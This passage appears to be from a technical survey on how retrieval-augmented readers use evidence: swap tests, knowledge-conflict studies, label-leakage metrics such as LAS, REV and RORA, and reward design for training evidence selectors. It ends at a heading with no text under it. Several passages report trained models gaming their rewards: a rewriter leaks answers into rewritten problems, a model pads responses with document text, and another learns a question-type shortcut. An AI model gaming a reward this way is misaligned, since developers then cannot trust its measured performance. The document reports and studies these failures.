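When the gain is near zero, the researcher can change the evidence and see whether the reader's answer changes too. A *swap test* replaces the fact that gives the answer with a plausible alternative, for example by changing "Canberra" to "Melbourne" throughout the passage. A reader that relies on the passage should then answer "Melbourne".

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a language model to build such swaps. Given the question and the correct answer, the model proposes a different real entity of the same type, such as another city or film. The new entity must be a plausible answer and not a variant of the old one. A verifier then answers the question from the edited passages alone, which shows whether they support the new answer.

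This table combines the swap test with the two accuracy measurements. It assumes that the original evidence contains the gold answer.

| Without evidence | With evidence | After the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | New answer | The reader took the answer from the evidence |
| Wrong | Right | Old answer | The rest of the evidence helped the reader recall or work out the answer |
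| Wrong | Wrong | New answer | The reader can use this evidence, so the gold answer or its wording may be at fault |
| Wrong | Wrong | Another answer | The reader ignored or misunderstood good evidence |
| Right | Right | New answer | The evidence was redundant, but the reader does read it |
| Right | Right | Old answer | The reader relied on its prior knowledge, or rejected the false version |
| Right | Wrong | Any | Something in the evidence misled or disturbed the reader |

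Comparing the reader's wrong answers with and without the passage can show whether it ignored the passage or misunderstood it. If the reader outputs "Sydney" both times, it probably ignored the passage. If its answer changes from "Sydney" to "Perth" when the passage is added, the passage affected it but was misread. Random sampling can also produce either pattern, so the test needs repeated samples or many questions.

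Useless evidence has no answer-bearing fact to swap, so the researcher can instead insert a sentence that states the answer. If the reader then answers correctly, it was reading that part of the prompt, and the original text probably contained nothing useful to it. If the reader still answers wrongly, the researcher can conclude little about the original text from the zero gain.

Probabilities make the test more sensitive. *Search From the Start* (2026) measures

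log *p*(original answer) − log *p*(swapped answer)

with no evidence, with the original evidence and with the edited evidence. Suppose a reader gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 and "Melbourne" 0.30 on its own, a difference of 1 bit. With the original passage the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.03, or 5 bits. With the edited passage they are 0.08 and 0.64, or −3 bits. The accuracy gain at temperature zero is zero, because the reader says "Canberra" with and without the original passage. Yet changing one name moved the reader's preference by 8 bits. A reader that ignored the passage would stay at 1 bit throughout.

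### What the swap test cannot show

A reader can pass the test by copying any city name in the evidence, so it may answer "Melbourne" after the swap without having understood the passage. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) therefore combines edits that should change the answer with edits that should not, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant insertion. For instance, inserting an unrelated sentence about Melbourne would expose a reader that copies city names.

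Deleting the fact is another useful edit. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence identifies a museum's founder and gives her birthplace. After the passage with the birthplace was deleted, the trained agent correctly answered that the evidence did not contain it. But a reader can depend on its evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The same agent was given the statement that not all of six sensors had passed a test, and it concluded that some had passed, which doesn't follow.

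A reader may also follow the swap because it had no competing knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) checks for this by testing each model's recall on 2,146 prompts without any conflict. Some small models almost never produced the right book author or company founder, so when they accept a false one, it shows little about how they treat real conflicts.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A reader that still answers "Canberra" after the swap may have relied on the original passage because it agreed with what the reader already knew, then rejected the false version. The swap test measures how the reader handles a contradiction, which ordinary evidence usually doesn't contain.

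A wrong answer after a swap also doesn't prove that the reader fell back on memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced all the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. They wrote rules to keep each text coherent, so that the dead and injured, for example, still added up to the total casualties. Nine models answered questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest fall for any type of question was 15.7 points.

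The models' mistakes rarely matched the real facts, as they often should have if the models had been skipping the text and recalling stored answers. Instead, unfamiliar content seems to have made their reasoning less reliable. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7 points on questions whose answers the text stated outright. However, the invented questions also used invented names, so they offered few cues for recall. Memory is much more likely to interfere when researchers edit one fact in the passage and leave the question unchanged. They should therefore count separately the answers that match the original fact, the edited fact, and neither.

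### Explanations that barely change the predictions

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where the evidence is an explanation. *Simulatability* measures how well an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers often replace the person with a language model, the *simulator*. Here the simulator is the reader, and the "gold answer" is the prediction of the model under study, the *task model*, even if that prediction was wrong.

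The task models were classifiers for six datasets. They sorted film reviews into positive and negative, news stories into topics, short texts into emotions, and biographies into occupations. Each sample had 40 texts, half of which the task model had classified correctly. The simulator could see up to 20 of these with the task model's predictions, and had to predict how the task model classified the other 20. The researchers drew 50 such samples for each set of classes.

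The study compared prompts with and without three kinds of explanation. *Concepts* summarise what the classifier has learned as groups of related words, *attributions* show how much each word contributed to a prediction, and *rationales* justify a prediction in ordinary sentences. The barest prompt contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations, examples or information about the classifier's behaviour.

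With that bare prompt, the simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Let *a* be the share of the task model's correct predictions that the simulator matches, and *b* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Because the samples are balanced,

score = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

A simulator that always gave the true class would match every correct prediction and no errors, and would score 0.5. Since *a* can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires 0.5*b* to be at least 0.2, so *b* must be at least 0.4. The simulator must have reproduced at least 40% of the task model's errors without being told anything about them. If it matched only 90% of the correct predictions, it must have reproduced half the errors. (The balance applies to all 40 texts, so the bound is approximate for the 20 that the simulator predicts.)

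The likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models. A surgeon's biography that mostly describes general medical practice could lead either model to predict "physician". Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the dataset's labels.

For three of the four simulators, the gains from adding explanations were small compared with the variation between experimental settings. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712, averaged over three kinds of prompt, even though their explanations differed sharply. One described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" and marked them as evidence against the class.

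The researchers suggest that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and treat the explanations as secondary. Several results fit this. Predictions mostly stayed the same whatever the prompt contained. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own guesses were worse. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

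On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time. On balanced samples, that implies a score near 0.5, so the score could still have risen by about half the scale. A high starting score therefore can't explain why explanations added so little there.

But Poché and colleagues point out that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have added little to the simulators' prior knowledge, or they may have been useful but the simulators still predicted the true class because that was easier. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so a stronger model might make better use of the same explanations. A swap test would help separate these possibilities. If replacing the explanations with ones that described a different pattern of errors left the predictions unchanged, it would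 be more likely that the simulators had ignored them.

An earlier version of the method tried to force simulators to use the explanations by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The bare prompt should then do no better than chance, which leaves plenty of room for a gain. The trouble is that an explanation can earn this gain by revealing which class each label stands for. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose "concepts" were just the original class names, so that it linked "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier behaves, yet it outscored every real method on every type of prompt with hidden names. Hiding the names in the explanations as well would not solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" would still identify the dentists. (Researchers have developed corrections for this kind of label leakage.)

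### When the evidence contradicts the reader's memory

Studies differ widely on whether readers follow a false document. Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers set up the conflict between the document and the reader's prior knowledge. The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and one false sentence for each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, with the last column based on 100 of the questions.

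| Model | False sentence and question only | Prompt also quotes the model's own answer | Model gave its own answer in an earlier turn | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

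The first setup alone would suggest that GPT-5.5 accepts almost anything it reads, but the last suggests that it can usually disregard a false sentence. Gemini hardly resisted after committing to an answer, but it did resist when told to. DeepSeek's figure in the fourth column is low partly because about a quarter of its responses gave neither answer.

Familiarity with the subject also mattered after a model had committed to an answer. Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best-known ones. However, closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%, so on roughly half the questions the false answer did not conflict with correct knowledge. When the prompt quoted Llama's own answer, Llama switched to the false one 83.0% of the time if its answer had been wrong and 56.6% if it had been right. GPT-5.5 switched about 98% of the time in both cases.

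How researchers write the false evidence may also matter. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two older experiments. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models ignored the edited passage about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the old one, which a reader could take as a sign of error. But the two experiments also used models from different generations, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the evidence directly.

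*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found that models were almost as faithful to false facts as to true ones. Nine open-weight models turned short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. Some facts were true, some were invented, and some combined real entities falsely. Another model, Kimi K3, rated each sentence's faithfulness to the supplied facts from 1 to 5. Sentences based on false facts scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones.

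Even that small difference may come from the rating. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same sentences, the penalty for false facts was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. On a sample that human annotators also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for false ones. This difference in leniency is several times the size of the measured effect.

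The task probably also leaves less room for conflict than question answering does, because a model can put a supplied date into a sentence without recalling when the event happened. Many of the models could not recognise the false facts anyway. The best model sorted the inputs into true, false and invented with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. There were still some exceptions. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical date, 1620.

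In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a different test. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, asks each question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a minimally edited context that doesn't. The prompt tells the reader to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if it is insufficient. A faithful reader should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. Most of the 39 models tested (35 by the researchers' count) answered when the evidence was insufficient more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that the models took them from memory despite the instruction. Within most model families, larger models did this more often.

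One part of the benchmark uses contexts that contradict real-world facts and counts the false answer they support as correct. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of questions correctly from the original contexts but only 42.1% from the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 86.4% to 34.5%. Under a very similar instruction, all five of Jeripity Venkata's models gave the false answer essentially every time.

The form of the evidence could explain much of this contrast. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences nearly repeat the wording of the question, so the reader only has to copy a name. The false contexts in PFaithBench come from ConFiQA, which includes multi-step questions and passages with several false facts. At each step, the reader has to use a false fact that it might otherwise replace with a true one. Abstentions account for only a small part of the fall, since Llama 3.3 abstained on 13.8% of the questions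 with false contexts and 6.5% of those with the original contexts. Some of the remaining errors may be failures of reasoning, as in MemoReason, rather than recall.

A swap test result therefore applies only to the prompt and kind of edit tested. Testing whether a deployed reader uses its evidence should involve the deployed instructions and passages about as long and complicated as the real ones.

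### Training readers to rely on the evidence

If a reader neglects good evidence, developers can train it to pay more attention. *CTRL-RAG* rewards a reader for writing responses that depend on a supporting document. Let *y* be the reader's own response and *D* the retrieved documents. For each supporting document *d*, the method removes *d* and measures how far the probability of the same response falls. The largest fall is

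log *p*(*y* | *q*, *D*) − min over *d* of log *p*(*y* | *q*, *D* without *d*).

The method divides this by the square root of the response's length and sets small or negative values to zero. Without a correction for length, the model learned to pad its responses with repeated material from the documents.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the response is correct, so a reader can earn it by repeating a false document. The researchers therefore tried multiplying it by a score for correctness. On PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep stored knowledge from helping, Qwen3-8B scored 84.7% before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 86.7% with the correctness reward alone, 88.1% with the document reward alone and 89.4% with the two multiplied together. When the model answered without reasoning first, the document reward alone did no better than correctness alone, at 76.6%.

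The researchers also tracked accuracy with and without documents during training. Accuracy without documents stayed about the same, while the gain from documents rose by about 6 points. The documents had not improved, so the reader must have been making better use of them. The final model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, a gain of 55.9 points. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 model gained 42.9 points, but this comparison is less informative because the two models had different training.

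Changing what the model learns in pretraining can have a similar effect. *Search From the Start* pretrained a model to use search. This model did worse than an ordinary model when answering closed-book, but it was better at predicting the answer that the evidence supported, especially when the evidence was false. Cohen and colleagues pretrained models on anonymised text. These models also depend on the context, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than ordinary models' confidence did.

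Training a reader to rely on evidence can go wrong if another cue is easier to learn. Zhang, Peng and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1-8B for answering when the context was sufficient and abstaining when it wasn't. In one version, all the sufficient contexts came with multi-hop questions and all the insufficient ones with single-hop questions. The model learned to decide whether to answer from the question type. It answered 63% of the multi-hop questions that it should have declined, and declined 62% of the single-hop questions that it could have answered. Training on each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context reduced these rates to 18% and 8%.

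The balance of answerable and unanswerable questions in training also mattered. Both Llama models tested answered every unanswerable question when trained only on answerable ones, and mostly abstained when trained only on unanswerable ones. An even mix worked best or nearly best.

### Training readers to resist misleading evidence

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has nearly the opposite aim. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the reader answer each training question both with and without the retrieved context. It then scores the answers written without the context as responses to the prompt that includes it. If those answers are correct, training makes the reader more likely to give them even when the context supports a different answer. The method also reduces the penalty when they are wrong, so that the reader doesn't learn to stop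 using its own knowledge altogether.

The table shows exact match for Qwen2.5-7B on multi-hop questions. The columns use separate sets of questions, and the real-world answer counts as correct in both.

| Reader | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, question only | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Untrained, with context | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, with context | 77.6% | 26.9% |
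| Knowledgeable-R1, with context | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Wrong context roughly halved the untrained reader's accuracy. Knowledgeable-R1 did far better than standard training when the context was wrong, but lost 2.5 points when it was correct. The researchers report that giving more weight to answers that use the context closed this gap and kept most of the improvement.

An untrained reader that ignored every wrong context would have scored about 26%, so resistance alone can't explain the 43.9%. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 89.6% on the questions the untrained reader could answer without context, which contributes about 23 points. The other 21 points come from questions the untrained reader got wrong. Training must also have improved the reader's recall or taught it something about the dataset.

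Which training is better depends on how often the retrieved context is right. If *c* is the share of contexts that are right, Knowledgeable-R1 loses 2.5*c* points and gains 17.0(1 − *c*) compared with standard training, so it scores higher overall when *c* is below about 87%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the threshold is about 76%. Both thresholds depend on real retrieval errors resembling the false contexts in the test, but most real errors are probably less systematic.

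The two aims conflict in a swap test because a swapped passage is a misleading context. A reader trained to resist such contexts will often keep its old answer, which the test counts as a failure to use the evidence. *CTRL-RAG* has the reverse problem, and acknowledges that its reward may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a wrong document. A reader often can't tell from the text alone whether an unexpected fact is an error or recent news.

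When researchers use a reader only to measure evidence, a compliant reader, which follows the passage it is given, is usually more informative than a resistant one. It answers correctly after a true passage and incorrectly after a false one, so the gains distinguish the two passages. A resistant reader that already knows the answer shows a gain near zero for both. Users of a deployed reader that handles untrusted web pages may need that resistance.

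## What if the evidence only states the answer?

A compliant reader will also copy an unsupported answer. Suppose the selector looks nothing up and writes "The answer is Canberra." The weaker reader's probability for Canberra might rise from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of 4.25 bits, compared with only 3 bits from the encyclopedia sentence. This is called *label leakage*, where evidence raises the reader's score by revealing the expected answer without supporting it.

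Containing the answer is not the fault. The encyclopedia sentence contains it too, and for a question like this one, good evidence has to. What matters is what the text would have said if the answer had been different. If the capital were Sydney, the encyclopedia would almost certainly name Sydney, but a selector assigned to defend Canberra would write the same sentence regardless. The weight that a text naming Canberra deserves is the ratio

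*p*(text names Canberra | Canberra is the capital) / *p*(text names Canberra | it is not).

If the ratio is 100 for the encyclopedia, a reader that starts at a probability of 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) should move to 0.84 (odds of 100 to 19). For the assigned selector the ratio is 1, so the reader should stay at 0.05, but a trusting reader copies the answer in both cases.

A selector that gives its own best guess as evidence is an intermediate case. Suppose it answers 80% of questions correctly from memory, the reader answers 40% correctly, and the reader always copies the selector's answer. The reader's accuracy rises by 40 percentage points without either model using a document. The improvement is real, but it measures the selector's prior knowledge. The selector's wrong answers, one in five, are also stated as confidently as its correct ones.

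A gain score alone cannot distinguish evidence that supports an answer from evidence that only states it, because the score depends only on how the reader responds. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, another sentence of the same length. When neither deletion changed the reader's answer, the answer's log-probability fell further without the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A score that compared the reader's predictions across its whole vocabulary identified the supporting sentence in 82.7% of pairs. That score needs the original text for comparison, so it might help to check a summary against its documents, but Lei and Liu tested it only on removed evidence and not on invented answers.

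### Selectors that write their own evidence

Leakage is easiest when the selector writes the text. *Less Is More* (2025) trains a model to summarise documents for a frozen reader, and rewards it based on exact match and word overlap between the reader's answer and the gold answer. A summary containing only the right answer could receive the maximum reward.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of cheating in a model that rewrites mathematics problems so that frozen models can solve them. A useful rewrite turns "the sum of all of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" into a series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and rises in steps of 3. A rewrite leaks if it includes the answer. When the researchers trained without a penalty for leakage, validation accuracy rose quickly and then declined. Final accuracy across three solvers and two test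 sets was only 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty.

### Where the text came from

The simplest safeguard against unsourced assertions is to let the selector only quote, and to have a program confirm that each quotation appears in the source document. "The answer is Canberra" then fails the check unless a document says it. The check does not catch misleading selections of genuine quotations, which persuaded many of Perez and colleagues' human readers of wrong answers.

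Fact-checking research shows that the author and date of a text matter too. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied datasets in which a model judges a claim from evidence. Much of that evidence came from articles by professional fact-checkers, which already give the verdict. Such an article is a good source for someone asking about an old claim. But a system meant to judge new claims won't have one, so its score on the dataset is a poor guide to how it will perform. None of the datasets of real-world claims they surveyed had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaked verdicts.

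They also found that content alone often can't settle a claim. Fact-checkers rejected a claim that COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks by showing that it rested on a false assumption about an ingredient, not by finding a document that said no sharks would die. Of 75 false claims the researchers analysed, fact-checkers refuted 49 by relying on a link between the evidence and the claimant's source or reasoning.

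Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much stated verdicts help language models. They took the fact-checking articles for 2,982 political claims and removed by hand everything that gave away the verdict or commented on the claim afterwards. For a photo said to show a crash in Indiana, they cut the remark that the photo "doesn't show it" but kept the fact that a photographer took it in Texas a year earlier. This shortened the evidence by about 18%, and the models' macro-F1, an average of F1 over the five possible verdicts, fell by 22% on average. Not all of that drop is leakage, because some of the deleted commentary connected one fact to another, and a model may have needed those connections to reason correctly.

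Manual filtering is slow. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) instead trains a classifier to sort evidence into the three categories in its title. It flags sentences such as "But we rated the statement as True", which appears in a widely used dataset.

### Separating explanations that give the answer away

Researchers who study explanations have tried to correct the score itself. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a small language model, T5-Base, as the simulator, which predicts another model's output. For each item, it predicted the output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. The researchers classed an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the output correctly from it alone.

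*Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) averages the accuracy gain over the input alone within each group and then gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of the others).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.30, while the other 20 have an average gain of −0.05. The plain mean is 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.23. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one, and the result is (0.30 − 0.05)/2 = 0.125.

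The adjustment changed some rankings. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of outputs, slightly more than the 90.1% for explanations written by people. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones 14.7. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their item-by-item gains correlated less closely (0.29). They judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak.

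Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a defect in itself. By their test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in their first dataset and 97% in their second, a version of SNLI. At 97%, only 30 items in a test of 1,000 don't leak, and those 30 determine half the score. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of LAS is about 0.046, compared with 0.016 for the plain mean. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

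Equal weighting also leaves half of the leaking group's gain in the score. If 99 bare assertions have an average gain of 0.30 and one irrelevant sentence has a gain of 0, the adjusted score is 0.15, even though none of the 100 texts supports the answer.

### Counting only what goes beyond the answer

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a metric, also called REV, that includes the answer in the input with or without the explanation. A language model first combines the question and answer into a *vacuous* statement. For example, "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV is the conditional usable information that the explanation adds to this statement, estimated with two fine-tuned copies of T5-Large. An explanation that only restates the answer should add nothing.

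The main test used ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with better explanations. REV gave vacuous statements a low score, whereas LAS scored them highly. Crowdworkers also rated explanations from four sources, one human and three automatic, for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers, while LAS reversed the last two.

REV measures how strongly an explanation supports the answer it comes with, even if that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning of two older models. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. They acknowledge that REV doesn't check facts and recommend reporting it alongside accuracy.

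If the vacuous statement already reveals the answer, the copy given only this statement should predict the answer almost perfectly, leaving nothing for the explanation to add. An explanation can still receive a positive REV score on multiple-choice questions, partly because the evaluator isn't given the question or the options separately and has to identify which words of the statement are the answer. An explanation can help identify them without giving any reasons. In a later test by other researchers, merely restating the question received a REV score of 0.436.

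### Training the evaluator to disregard the giveaway

Those researchers, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to remove the effect of the leaking words. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words that contribute most to its predictions across the dataset count as leaking, on the assumption that such a model can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
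2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" also becomes "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a predictor that works equally well on each. Words that change from version to version are then no help.

The score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the correct answer minus the log-probability assigned by a model that sees only the question. Blanking out the words that give away the answer would be simpler, but a blank's position can reveal the missing word. For example, a blank just before a main verb is probably a "not".

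The table shows results on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The genuine explanations list relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. The uncorrected score is an ordinary log-probability gain from fine-tuned models.

| Explanation | Uncorrected gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
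| Relevant facts and "The answer is True" | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" only | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

A model that assigns equal probability to both answers to a true-or-false question can gain at most 0.69 nats, and a bare assertion of the answer supplied nearly all of that. Adding the relevant facts to the assertion made no difference. LAS and REV both ranked those facts below some text that did not support the answer. RORA scored the facts well above the bare assertion, and their score barely changed when the assertion was added.

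Jiang and colleagues designed these leaking texts themselves, so the test favours a method built to resist them. The comparison with human ratings is more independent. For explanations written by four language models, RORA's item-by-item scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and REV's had 0.05. But annotators were told not to judge factual accuracy, and RORA doesn't check it either, so an invented fact that fits the answer can score as well as a true one.

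### Asking a different question

Another approach is to change the question so that a leaked answer doesn't help. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) uses an explanation to rewrite the hypothesis that a model has judged. If the model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl." The model isn't given the explanation, so the explanation can't leak the label. Jiang and colleagues object that most explanations are too complex to turn into logic.

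*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows a judge the model's explanation and asks it to predict the model's answer to an altered question. In one condition, the explanation raised the judge's accuracy across all questions from 47.9% to 71.2%. However, the judge could decline to guess, and the share of questions on which it guessed rose from 62.3% to 94.0%. Its accuracy when it guessed barely changed (76.9% without the explanation and 75.7% with it). The explanation mainly made the judge more willing to guess, although maintaining that accuracy may itself be an improvement if the additional questions were harder.

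### From explanations to factual evidence

LAS, REV and RORA all discount the part of a text that reveals the answer. That makes sense for an explanation, since the answer is already known and the question is what supports it. But a reader uses factual evidence to find the answer.

The corrections would therefore discard what makes the encyclopedia sentence about Canberra useful. LAS would probably classify it as leaking, along with most passages that answer a question directly. REV would compare it with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which is practically the same sentence, and measure no new information. RORA would replace "Canberra" with other cities and train the evaluator to ignore the name.

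Leakage penalties in training have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues penalise a rewritten problem when the gold answer's perplexity falls by more than a set ratio, or equivalently, when its log-probability gain per token exceeds a threshold. A large gain on a mathematics problem may mean that the rewrite leaks the answer, but a retrieved passage is meant to produce such a gain.

The corrections transfer better when the expected answer is a judgment about the evidence, such as "true" or "refuted". Source documents don't normally contain such a verdict, so a text that states one is suspect. When the answer is a name or date that documents do normally report, checking where the text came from is a better test.

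A leakage baseline would also help. Poché and colleagues found that a baseline of bare class names beat every real method once the labels were hidden, and they recommend including a leakage baseline whenever labels are hidden. For factual questions, the equivalent would be to show the reader the selector's own closed-book answer in place of the evidence. Suppose the reader scores 40% alone, 80% with the selector's closed-book answers and 83% with the documents the selector chose. The documents then added only 3 points over the closed-book answers. They may still be worth supplying, because a user can check a document but not a model's memory.

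## When does the reader's accuracy give a usable reward for training an evidence selector?

Developers who train a selector by reinforcement learning often set the reward to 1 if the reader answers correctly with the chosen evidence and 0 if it doesn't. This reward can improve the evidence only if the reader succeeds on some attempts at a question and fails on others, and the evidence affects which attempts succeed. Both conditions tend to fail when the reader already knows the answer.

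### Comparing attempts at the same question

Many search agents learn by *group-relative training*, usually with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The agent makes several attempts at each question, with its own queries and documents each time, and each attempt gets a reward. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, define the *advantage* of attempt *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

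Training makes the agent's outputs from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With five attempts and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantage can take only a few values.

| Correct attempts out of five | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.45 | −1.79 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −1.10 |
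| 2 | 1.10 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 1.79 | −0.45 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. For a success rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵.

If each of five independent attempts is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the group includes both correct and incorrect answers is 0.94 at *p* = 0.5, but only 0.23 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.05 at *p* = 0.99. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 768 groups of five attempts from short training runs. In 332 groups (43%), all five attempts had the same answer score, and in 183 of those, every attempt scored zero. In a smaller sample from later in training, all attempts had the same score in 77 of 128 groups.

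Mixed groups can do more damage than tied groups, which waste computing time. If the reader names Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time, whatever documents it sees, about 20% of five-attempt groups will contain exactly one failure. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.79. Training makes that attempt's queries less likely, even though its documents may have been the best of the five. The failure came from the reader's random sampling, which is a large source of error when each attempt produces only one answer.

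These mistakes are random and equally likely with good or bad evidence, so they don't push the selector in any consistent direction, but they do add noise to the updates from other questions. Suppose the selector finds useful evidence on 30% of its attempts. If the reader succeeds 80% of the time with useful evidence and 10% without it, 77% of the correct attempts had useful evidence. If the reader succeeds 95% of the time either way, 30% of the correct attempts had useful evidence, and so did 30% of the wrong ones.

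Failures on familiar questions can still help train the selector if some evidence misleads the reader. Suppose one attempt in ten returns a misleading document that lowers the reader's success rate from 0.95 to 0.60. Those attempts would account for 47% of all failures. A selector trained on such questions may learn to avoid misleading documents, though it will learn little about finding helpful ones.

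Dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise worse. The lone failure is 0.8 below the group's mean, but after the division it has as much weight as a lone success on a question that the reader could not otherwise answer. The division also undoes much of the benefit of sampling more answers from the reader. At a success rate of 0.95, 92% of groups of five attempts have unequal average scores, and so produce an update, when the reader answers ten times per attempt, compared with 23% when it answers once. The division then enlarges the small differences between those averages to the usual size. Developers who average several answers should therefore skip the division, or ignore groups whose scores vary no more than chance would predict.

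*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further error that would remain even if the evidence caused every failure. Only mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong attempts, produce updates, and their average reward tends to be closer to 0.5 than the true success rate is. Training therefore gives correct attempts too little credit on hard questions and too much on sufficiently easy ones, where it also penalises wrong attempts too lightly. At a success rate of 0.95, a correct attempt is only 0.05 better than average, but in mixed groups of five it scores on average about 0.22 above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

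### Why subtracting a baseline changes nothing

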